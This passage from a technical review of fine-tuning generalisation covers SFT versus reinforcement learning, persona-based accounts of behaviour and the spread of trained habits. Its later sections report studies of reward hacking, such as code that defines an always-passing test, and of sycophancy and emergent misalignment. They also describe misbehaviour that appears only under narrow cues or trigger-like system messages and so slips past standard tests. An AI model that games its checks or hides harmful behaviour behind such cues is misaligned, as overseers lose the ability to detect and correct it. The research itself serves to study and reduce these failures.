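Supervised fine-tuning lowered every score, and the drop on navigation was severe. The evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is weaker in the card game, where it added only three or four points and the model still failed about 85% of the time. The gain also depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. In a separate comparison, the improvement under the new rule was 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking but 0.48 with one.

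Reinforcement learning also trained on prompts where face cards counted as 10, and a model that always uses 10 gets the full reward on those. The reward therefore can't have taught the model which rule to use. A more likely explanation is that reinforcement learning disturbed the starting model's use of the instructions less than supervised fine-tuning did. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* cites two earlier studies in which models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closer to their starting behaviour.

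Another result from Chu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they applied reinforcement learning to a checkpoint that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning, the model kept using the training rule and its performance under the new rule didn't recover. But some supervised fine-tuning was necessary, because without it the base model gave such long and disorganised answers that every reinforcement learning run failed.

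"Memorises" is also a questionable description of the failure. The researchers define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples. A model can fail the test with new card values by consistently applying one wrong rule, without copying anything.

### Fixed and varied prompts

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* attributes poor generalisation to the training prompts rather than the training method. Its experiments tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the models learned to answer with "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts renamed these moves as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

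The models mostly followed the changed instructions early in supervised fine-tuning, but stopped as training continued. To find out what they were doing instead, the researchers gave them prompts with a new rule but marked their answers by the old one. In the card game, Llama scored 71% on training-style prompts, 0% when face cards counted as 5, and 68% when the prompt stated a new value but the marking still used 10. It could play almost as well as before but was ignoring the stated values. In Sokoban, both models scored at least 90% when marked by the old move names and 0% when they had to use the new ones.

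Qwen was an exception in the card game. Its accuracy fell from 61% to 23% when face cards counted as 5, but always counting them as 10 can't explain the drop, because its answers scored only 1% when marked by the old rule.

The researchers then varied the prompts. For Sokoban, they replaced the four move names in each training example with random words and explained these words in the prompt. For the card game, they used several sets of face-card values, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. The table gives Qwen's success rates in the card game. The reinforcement learning run began with 10 steps of supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

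| Training | Face cards count as 10 | Count as 5 | Count as 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed prompt | 61% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 78% | 71% | 7% | 1% |
| Worked reasoning, fixed prompt | 95% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 96% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93% | 80% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts help because they make the shortcut fail during training. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training hands contain a face card with a stated value other than 10, and a model that always uses 10 gives the correct value a probability of $\epsilon$. Compared with a model that reads the value perfectly, its average loss per hand is higher by

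$$q \log \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

With a fixed prompt, $q$ is zero and the shortcut adds no loss. If $q$ is 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, it adds 0.46 nats of loss per hand. The hands where the shortcut fails also produce much larger gradients than those the model already gets right, so even a small share of them can change what the model learns.

The number of variations matters too. With only two sets of values in the training data, a model could learn a separate response for each without learning to use the values in general. Random words make this much harder, because there are too many combinations to learn separately. Symbol tuning replaced familiar labels with thousands of arbitrary ones for the same reason. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* also tested penalties that keep the model close to its original weights or predictions. These helped less than varied prompts, which isn't surprising,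 since such penalties (like the prompt loss discussed earlier) limit how far a model moves but give no information about which rule is right.

### Why 11, 12 and 13 are harder than 5

Varied prompts raised Qwen's success rate to 71% when face cards counted as 5, but the rate stayed at 7% when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The test with higher values measures more than whether a model reads the prompt, because it also requires arithmetic with numbers that never appear as card values in training.

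The small number of possible hands may explain why this is so difficult. If every card is worth between 1 and 10, there are only 715 different sets of four values, and the training data had 10,000 examples, or about 14 per set on average. A model could do well by remembering a solution for each common set, without learning to search for one. If face cards then count as 5, a model that reads the prompt can still use its remembered solutions, but if they count as 13, it has none for hands that include a face card. The experiments don't establish that the models relied on memory, but this would explain why varied prompts helped so much in one test and hardly at all in the other.

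Training on worked reasoning enabled the model to handle the higher values. A model that writes out its attempts can check whether a combination reaches 24 and try another if it doesn't. In Sokoban, though, worked reasoning alone left much of the shortcut in place. When the moves were renamed as numbers, Llama reached only 43% after training on worked reasoning with fixed prompts, compared with 95% when the training prompts also varied.

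These experiments show that the standard supervised loss can teach a model to follow new instructions if the examples are good enough. They don't show that supervised fine-tuning would have worked without reinforcement learning, because the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3 8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. They also reported each model at the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions, which a developer couldn't choose without knowing the new conditions in advance.

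### Training length and the quality of examples

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some reports of poor generalisation came from stopping training too early. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems paired with long reasoning written by Qwen3 32B. After one pass through the data, one of these models, Qwen3 14B, had improved greatly in mathematics but gained little in programming and science, and had become worse at following instructions. Earlier studies had found much the same.

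With eight passes, many scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. The model's answers became much longer early in training and shorter again as the scores recovered. The researchers think the model copied the length of the reasoning before it learned to reason effectively. The table gives Qwen3 14B's final scores after training on different versions of the data.

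| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems with short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
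| A simple arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The arithmetic game resembles General Points and contains almost no mathematical knowledge, yet training on it improved performance in programming and science. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model had learned general procedures, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Training on the short human solutions lowered most scores, so a researcher who had used only those might have concluded that supervised fine-tuning doesn't generalise.

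Repeating problems helped more than adding new ones when the number of training steps was the same. A model trained on about 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9% in science, compared with 46.8% for one trained on 20,000 examples once. After sixteen passes with a high, constant learning rate, even the mathematics scores dropped.

The gains also depended on model size. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less than the 14-billion version, and the 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse, though it kept writing long answers. A small model may copy what reasoning looks like without learning to reason.

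Longer training had the opposite effect in the card game and Sokoban, where models followed new instructions early on and later stopped. The two findings are compatible because the training data differed. The long mathematical solutions contained procedures that were useful on other tasks, and models needed time to learn them. The card-game prompts were fixed, so models could do equally well in training without reading the stated values, and further training only strengthened their tendency to ignore them. How long to train therefore depends on whether the data teach the behaviour the developer wants.

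The mathematics training also made all three models that the researchers tested for safety more likely to answer harmful requests, and the effect was much larger after training with long reasoning than without it. In their reasoning, the models often justified answering, for instance by claiming an educational purpose. An automatic check found such passages in 67.3% of responses after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training on the same solutions without it, and 6.3% before training. The mathematics training included no harmful requests, so it left open whether a model should persist in solving a problem when the problem is harmful.

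### Matching the data that each method sees

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the usual comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning give reinforcement learning more data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several solutions to each mathematics problem and learns from all of them, while in supervised fine-tuning it typically sees one correct solution per problem.

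Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, then averaged its scores on 12 reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. Solutions written by the model trained with reinforcement learning worked better as training data than those from the stronger Qwen3 14B, and a mixture with 70% from the reinforcement learning model worked best.

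The researchers then increased the amount of data. Reinforcement learning had produced eight solutions per problem, about 39,000 of them correct in total. Supervised fine-tuning on the same number of correct solutions nearly closed the gap on the general tasks. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number produced during reinforcement learning, closed it. The researchers suggest that these helped, despite their wrong answers, because many still contained correct steps. When 90% of the data came from the reinforcement-learned model and 10% from Qwen3 14B, supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning.

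Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of scale to rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in the training data and found 138. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets also used the rare methods more often on tasks outside mathematics.

A proof about a simplified one-layer transformer supports this. Each question has $K$ correct methods, and the test prompts allow only one of them. Supervised fine-tuning does well on the test if the required method made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers to that question. If it made up at most $1/K$, the fine-tuned model's accuracy can't exceed one half. Reinforcement learning succeeds in both cases because it rewards all correct methods equally, so the model learns to use each of them. The proof assumes that the pretrained model already connects each clue in a question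 to the right answer, so it concerns which existing methods a model uses, not how it could acquire a new one.

Some of the measured differences may come from answer formats. MMLU-Pro, one of the 12 tasks, has up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The untuned Qwen model scored 9.2%, the one trained with reinforcement learning 45.7%, and the one tuned on a single Qwen3 14B solution per problem 1.1%. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain a score so far below chance. The model that scored 1.1% was probably giving answers in a form that the marking program didn't accept, as T0 did in Kung and Peng's experiment. If so, some of the apparent improvement in reasoning on new tasks comes from matching the test's format more closely.

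### What is left of the dispute

Supervised fine-tuning can do more than memorise, at least for models and data like these. But the most successful supervised runs on the card game, and those of Hou and colleagues, were trained on solutions from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. These runs show that supervised fine-tuning can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but a developer may still need reinforcement learning to get the first model to learn it.

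Ren and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning directly with reinforcement learning, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. Supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. The researchers don't claim that supervised fine-tuning is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computing power and reinforcement learning is sensitive to how developers set the reward.

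Other work still favours reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that it consistently beat supervised fine-tuning in legal translation, and cites a medical study where it had an eight-point advantage on unfamiliar questions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) acknowledges a gap in generalisation for models that process both images and text, and proposes narrowing it by filtering the supervised data. The method may matter because it affects which examples a model learns from. Reinforcement learning produces many solutions in the model's own style, while a supervised dataset includes such solutions only if someone adds them.

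*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes models that combine several policies, each with its own behaviour on different kinds of prompts. Reinforcement learning selected the policies with the highest reward on the training prompts. If two policies behave identically on those prompts, they get the same reward, so training can't select the one that also behaves well on other prompts.

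### What varied prompts cannot cover

Developers can vary the training examples only in ways they think of. Changing the values of the face cards taught Qwen to use those values, but barely improved its performance on five-card hands. Renaming the moves in Sokoban taught models to use the new names, but Qwen's success rate on a larger grid with two boxes fell from 19% to 9%. The range of variation can also be too narrow. A model trained on three kinds of English still wrote English when given a Spanish tag.

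Some features, such as a standard system message or a repeated phrase, stay the same throughout a training set without anyone intending it. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that models can learn to show a trained behaviour only when such a feature is present. According to *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, training on a very narrow set of examples can also change a model's behaviour far outside that set, in ways that are hard to predict from the examples.

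A test set doesn't reveal these problems if it comes from the same source as the training data. A model that always counts a king as 10 will pass every test in which a king is worth 10. To find out which rule the model has learned, someone has to think of the wrong rule and write a prompt on which that rule gives the wrong answer.

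## Which contexts switch a trained behaviour on

Behaviours that developers deliberately train into a language model often appear under some prompts but not others, and sometimes appear where nobody wanted them. One explanation is that the model infers from its prompt what kind of text it is continuing, and that tuning changes this inference more than it changes what the model can do.

### A weighted sum over tasks

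The idea began as an account of in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the fact that a document usually keeps to one kind of content. An encyclopedia biography, for instance, moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer which kind of document it is reading. If $k$ stands for the kind of document, or the task, the prediction is a weighted sum:

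$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k p(k \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{output} \mid k, \text{prompt})$$

GPT-3's top answer to the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", because it gives most weight to biographies as the source of the text, and in biographies a nationality follows a name. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the prediction becomes as good as possible, provided that each example adds more information about the task than the prompt's unnatural format takes away. Their proof uses a simplified artificial language and covers only pretraining. Kotha and colleagues later extended this account, called implicit inference, to fine-tuned models.

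As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model can either reply to a prompt or continue it as a document. When it replies, 90% of its outputs are useful answers, and when it continues, 10% are. Given a bare question, the base model has a 10% chance of replying, so it gives a useful answer with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Suppose tuning then multiplies the odds of replying by 81, whatever the prompt.

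| Prompt | Evidence for replying against continuing | Weight on replying, before → after | Useful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request laid out as a dialogue | 9 to 1 | 50% → 99% | 50% → 89% |
| Bare question | 1 to 1 | 10% → 90% | 18% → 82% |
| Half-finished list of quiz questions | 1 to 81 | 0.1% → 10% | 10% → 18% |

Tuning changes the odds of a reply equally in every row, without making the model any better at replying. Yet the trained behaviour dominates on the bare question and is rare on the quiz list. Someone who pasted the list hoping for answers would say that tuning hadn't carried over, while someone who wanted more quiz questions would complain that it had, because the model now replies to one such prompt in ten, up from about one in 700.

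Real training can also change how well a model does each task. A more serious problem is that many different weighted sums can produce the same predictions, so the formula explains nothing until the tasks are defined independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

### Characters instead of tasks

One proposal is that models infer characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. They don't claim the general idea as their own, and several people had proposed it before.

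The proposal makes predictions about how training spreads. For a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$, one asks what sort of character would say $y$ in reply to $x$. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. For two candidate characters $a$ and $b$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(a \mid x, y)}{p(b \mid x, y)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} \times \frac{p(y \mid x, a)}{p(y \mid x, b)}$$

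This could explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests may also express a wish to harm people. Suppose a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to answer such a request with insecure code. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of honesty, four examples turn them into 10 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asks for insecure code, however, both programmers would write it, and the examples leave the odds where they were. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, where they reword the training prompts so that the bad behaviour becomes an acceptable response to them. (Gradient descent moves much more gradually than this, so the numbers only illustrate the direction.)

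Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. Another group found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened something the model learned in pretraining.

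Other behaviour doesn't look much like that of any character. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and some meaningless strings make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limits in the underlying model, which distort the Assistant much as a poor author might write a clever character badly. They may be right, but the more behaviour is explained this way, the harder it is to say what would count against the theory. They are unsure how complete the theory is. They also warn that interpretability tools may be better at finding features left over from pretraining than features created by post-training, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is.

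### The spread of goblins at OpenAI

A trained habit spread beyond its intended context in OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but users and staff noticed a larger one after GPT-5.4.

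OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblin mentions to an optional personality called Nerdy, whose system message described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

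The reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose without them during training, by nearly the same proportion. The weighted sum allows for both the concentration of these mentions under the Nerdy instructions and their spread to other prompts. If training multiplies the odds of a rare word by the same factor in every context, the word becomes more common everywhere in the same proportion, and the relative differences between contexts stay the same.

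The habit may also have spread because developers reuse a model's outputs as data for later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A model can learn the habit directly from such examples in its ordinary training data, without generalising from the Nerdy prompt. The rise within a single training run is therefore better evidence of transfer between contexts than the rise from one model to the next.

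OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

### Distance from the default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why some behaviours stay in the context where they were trained and others spread beyond it. They suggest that a model has a shared default persona, which influences its behaviour under every system message, and a local persona for each particular message. Training in a context close to the default should change the shared persona, so the behaviour should spread widely. Training in a distant context should change mostly the local persona, so the behaviour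 should stay in that context.

They tested this with 15 training contexts, each a different system message. Some were ordinary ("You are a helpful assistant"), while others assigned a role such as a counsellor, a merchant or an amnesiac. In each context, they trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours, which gives 120 fine-tuned models:

- mentioning goblins in answers to all sorts of requests
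- keeping the reasoning short in mathematics problems
- sycophancy, where the training examples praised users who had correctly worked out a greatest common divisor, and the test was whether the model also confirmed wrong answers
- reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task, in this case by writing code that passes only the tests shown in the prompt.

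They then measured each behaviour under the training message and under the others. If $B(s)$ is how often the behaviour appears under message $s$, the narrowness of a model trained under $s_{\text{tr}}$ is

$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} B(s)$$

where $S$ contains the other messages, except any that ask for the behaviour outright. Qwen trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of answers with that message and 39.4% with others, so its narrowness was 16.6 points. For reward hacking the figures were 69.0% and 69.5%, which means that the behaviour had spread completely. A low score shows broad spread only if the model learned the behaviour in the first place, since a behaviour that appears nowhere also has a narrowness of zero.

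The researchers measured the distance between contexts by running the untrained model on 10,000 pieces of web text under each system message. They averaged the model's activations at the last input token across the texts to get that message's persona vector. Its distance from the default was one minus the cosine similarity between this vector and the one for a prompt with no added system message, averaged over a band of middle layers.

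Behaviours spread less widely when the distance was greater. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. This is useful because distance can be measured before any training. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few very distant contexts may account for part of the result. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the relationship is linear for every behaviour, and they recommend using distance only to rank contexts, not to estimate how far a given behaviour will spread.

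They also tested which part of the prompt each behaviour depends on. Using activation patching, they replaced the trained model's internal vectors at one layer with the untrained model's vectors for the same input, and checked whether the behaviour became rarer. They patched either the system message and the markers before the user's request, or the markers that open the assistant's turn.

In the goblin-trained models whose behaviour had stayed narrow, patching the system message greatly reduced the behaviour, while patching the assistant's markers had little effect. The goblin model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" showed the reverse. For reward hacking, the assistant's markers mattered more in most models, and patching them at a single layer in one broadly affected model lowered the rate from 72% to 46%. The researchers conclude that the default persona may act through the assistant's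 markers and local personas through the system message. A simpler explanation may be that every context contains the same assistant markers, so any behaviour that becomes attached to them will appear in every context, whether or not a persona is involved.

### Moving a context towards the default

A correlation between distance and spread could have some other cause, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance. In one set of experiments, they trained a model on one behaviour with no system message, then on a second behaviour under a specialised system message. The first stage made the second behaviour less narrow in every pair they tried. For example, training on goblins first lowered the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

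The effect was largest when both stages trained the same behaviour, partly because the first stage had already taught that behaviour everywhere. But in the goblin results, the second stage also added to the effect outside its own contexts. Mentions there reached 46.4% after the first stage alone, 0.4% after the second alone and 68.0% after both. The second stage therefore added more than 20 points when it followed training under the default, although it had almost no effect in those contexts by itself.

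In a more direct test, the researchers trained the model to give the same responses under a specialised message as it gave with no message. They used 8,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the target behaviours. They then trained each behaviour under a message describing a playful mentor, and the table shows the results.

| Preparation | Distance from default | Narrowness, goblins | Narrowness, sycophancy | Narrowness, reward hacking |
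|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor matched to competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated roles matched | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the mentor to the default made sycophancy and reward hacking spread almost everywhere. Goblin mentions still appeared mostly under the mentor message, even though the distance had shrunk by 94%, so distance can't be the only factor. Sycophancy also spread more widely when the researchers matched two roles unrelated to the mentor, which suggests that extra training of almost any kind has some effect.

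These interventions show that a developer can partly control how far a trained behaviour spreads. They are weaker evidence for a hierarchy of personas. If training makes a model respond to two prompts in the same way, one would expect whatever it learns next under one to appear under the other, even without such a hierarchy.

### Keeping the default where it was

If a behaviour spreads because training changes the default, protecting the default should contain it. Zhao and colleagues do this with persona-preserving regularisation, which adds a KL penalty to the training loss. In supervised fine-tuning the loss becomes

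$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid s_{\text{tr}}, x) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)$$

where $s_0$ is the default prompt, $p_0$ is the model before training and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. An ordinary KL penalty holds the model back on the prompts it is learning from. This one leaves those prompts alone and penalises changes under the default.

Qwen was trained on reward hacking under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it also reward hacked in 69.5% of answers under other prompts. With the penalty, this fell to 10.7%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. The penalty applied to only one of the other prompts, but reward hacking also became rare under many prompts not used in training. Mixing in the original model's own responses to default prompts worked about as well, so a developer could get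 most of the benefit by adding data.

The researchers also used the penalty in reinforcement learning, on programming problems with a faulty checker. A model could get full marks by defining its own test function that always passed. They trained Qwen under a message describing an expert programmer, then tested it under that message and three others, including one that prohibited reward hacking. The table gives average accuracy over the four messages and the range of hacking rates.

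| Training | Average accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23.3–45.1% |
| With persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

After standard training, the model cheated in 53.6% of its answers when the message told it not to. Persona-preserving regularisation almost eliminated cheating and kept the higher accuracy, while the ordinary penalty eliminated cheating by preventing most of the learning. But the accuracy gains are small, and results varied by several points between the three training runs. Some hacking also remained when a system message explained the loophole and encouraged the model to use it, at a rate of 7.6% with the weakest penalty tested.

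In reinforcement learning, the penalty also stopped the cheating under the training message, even though the penalty didn't apply there. In supervised fine-tuning, it had left the behaviour under that message intact. The researchers suggest this is because supervised fine-tuning demonstrates the behaviour in every example, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to find the trick by chance before any reward can reinforce it, and a model held close to its old default rarely does.

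### Forecasting spread to new topics

The context includes the topic as well as the system message. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied whether a persona, meaning a consistent pattern of behaviour with a short description such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic", spreads between topics, for example from unsafe medical advice to unsafe advice on home repairs. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and varied settings including the amount of data, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

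For each pair of topics, the results fell close to one straight line after a transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are how often the behaviour appears on the training topic and on the new one. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With an invented intercept of −0.5 and slope of 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, it would give unsafe repair advice 62% of the time.

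The lines fitted well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs of topics in the main comparison. Forecasting a model left out of the fit was harder, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. There were also clear exceptions. For example, when models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, one had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

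Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so these settings reduced spread only by reducing how much the model learned. Weight decay and LoRA barely changed the slope either.

The choice of layers affected the results for unsafe advice. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training late layers gave a lower slope than training early ones in all ten pairs of topics. The choice of layers made no difference for sycophancy, which appeared about as often on new topics as on the training topic.

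To use such a line, a developer first has to fit it to measurements of several models on both topics. The method can then reduce the testing needed on the next model, but it can't predict spread to a topic that nobody has measured.

### Facts that displace the default

A prompt can displace the default, just as training can. In an experiment posted on a forum in 2026, researchers prompted models with harmless facts about the life of a notorious historical figure, written as questions with first-person answers that never named him. After a handful of these facts, Llama 3.3 70B usually identified itself as him. Its answers to unrelated questions also became more harmful, although its weights hadn't changed. GPT-4.1 took on the identity too, but its other answers worsened much less.

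Lists of facts about cities, regional dishes or birds had no such effect, even when several times as long. This fits the weighted sum. The evidence from biographical facts adds up because they all point to one person, about whom the model learned a lot in pretraining, whereas a list of dishes doesn't point to anyone in particular. But Marks and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Fine-tuning can apparently produce a character that the same kind of material in a prompt doesn't.

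Models in the experiment may be following an implied instruction, as instruction tuning trains them to do, rather than changing character. A reader who tried a similar test found that Llama often commented on the pattern, for instance by remarking that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of someone. The researchers agreed that models given such facts in a prompt are mostly playing a role the user seems to want.

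Prompts that state a persona openly also have uneven effects. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, varied a described person's attributes one at a time, such as their tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's answers moved. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. In some models, the pattern of effects helped to predict answers to new questions. But when the researchers reworded the prompts, fitting the pattern again worked better than reusing the old one in all six models they tested, which suggests that the effects depend on the wording as well as the persona.

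### Too little spread and too much

In the weighted sum, trained behaviour spreads too little when evidence in the prompt outweighs the shift from tuning, and too much when the shift reaches contexts that should have kept their old behaviour. A developer who wants refusals of dangerous requests to survive every system message would make behaviour in other contexts match the default. The same developer would instead keep the default behaviour unchanged to confine a playful style to one personality setting. The training examples don't show whether a behaviour should spread or stay in one context. The one-sided training that made models less steerable had the same ambiguity.

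A trained behaviour that spreads too widely is easy to notice, as OpenAI's users noticed the goblins, but a harmful behaviour that appears only in a narrow context can go undetected in every test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this when they tested three remedies for emergent misalignment.

One remedy is to mix good examples in with the bad ones, but the model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question specified the maritime industry. When the prompt was a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were harmful.

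They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system message asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under the same system message was 22.3%. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the behaviour from prompts with such cues either.

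### Characters or similar prompts

These results, and much of the other evidence for personas, could mean only that a trained behaviour returns when a prompt resembles the training prompts. The 15 contexts in the persona hierarchy experiments came from a list that includes "Keep your reasoning short and concise" and a string of random tokens. Neither describes a character, but each has a "persona vector", which seems to measure how differently the model processes text after that message. The researchers compared spread only with distance from the default. If resemblance explains the results, the distance between the training message and each test message should predict spread better, and the researchers could test this with their 120 models.

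Inoculation prompting gives clearer evidence for resemblance. If it works by changing what an example implies about the Assistant's character, then a system message with the opposite meaning should bring out a well-behaved character. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt brought the bad behaviour back, and so did harmless messages of a similar form, even some that meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the model had trained on its own outputs or on examples with written-out reasoning.

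The model that learned to poison fish dishes also gave harmful answers to questions about money and boredom, which its training recipes didn't cover. Similarity to the training prompts doesn't explain these answers. It suggests that mentioning a fishing trip may trigger something, but most naturally a poisonous recipe. The wider misbehaviour is what we would expect if the model had learned to act as a character who means harm. Dubiński and colleagues therefore describe what the models learned as "conditional personas", which depend on small cues in the prompt.

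Some evidence suggests that characters also affect when a behaviour appears. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice under four system messages meant to act as triggers, then asked it general questions with and without the trigger.

| Trigger in the system message | Misaligned answers with trigger | Misaligned answers under other messages |
|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
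| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| The role of an artificial being made by alchemy | 67.0% | 27.7% |

The session number and the code never appear outside the training context, so a model could have used them as perfect signals, but they hardly confined the behaviour to that context. The message that described a character confined it best. This suggests that describing a character helps, but the evidence is weak because there were only four triggers and that message differs from a session number in many other ways.

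The idea of a "persona" seems much more useful for explaining what else a model will do once a behaviour is switched on than for explaining which prompts switch it on. To work out which prompts will do so, a developer has to know what the training prompts looked like, including features unrelated to character. For example, a request for a Python string reveals no bad intentions, but it was enough to bring out harmful answers that the standard questions almost never produced.

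## Conversations and agent runs that the training data did not contain

As a model responds, it reads both the user's prompt and everything it has written so far, including any mistakes. In a long conversation, or in an agent run, where the model works through a task using software tools, much of the context can be its own earlier output. Standard supervised fine-tuning gives the model no practice with its own mistakes.

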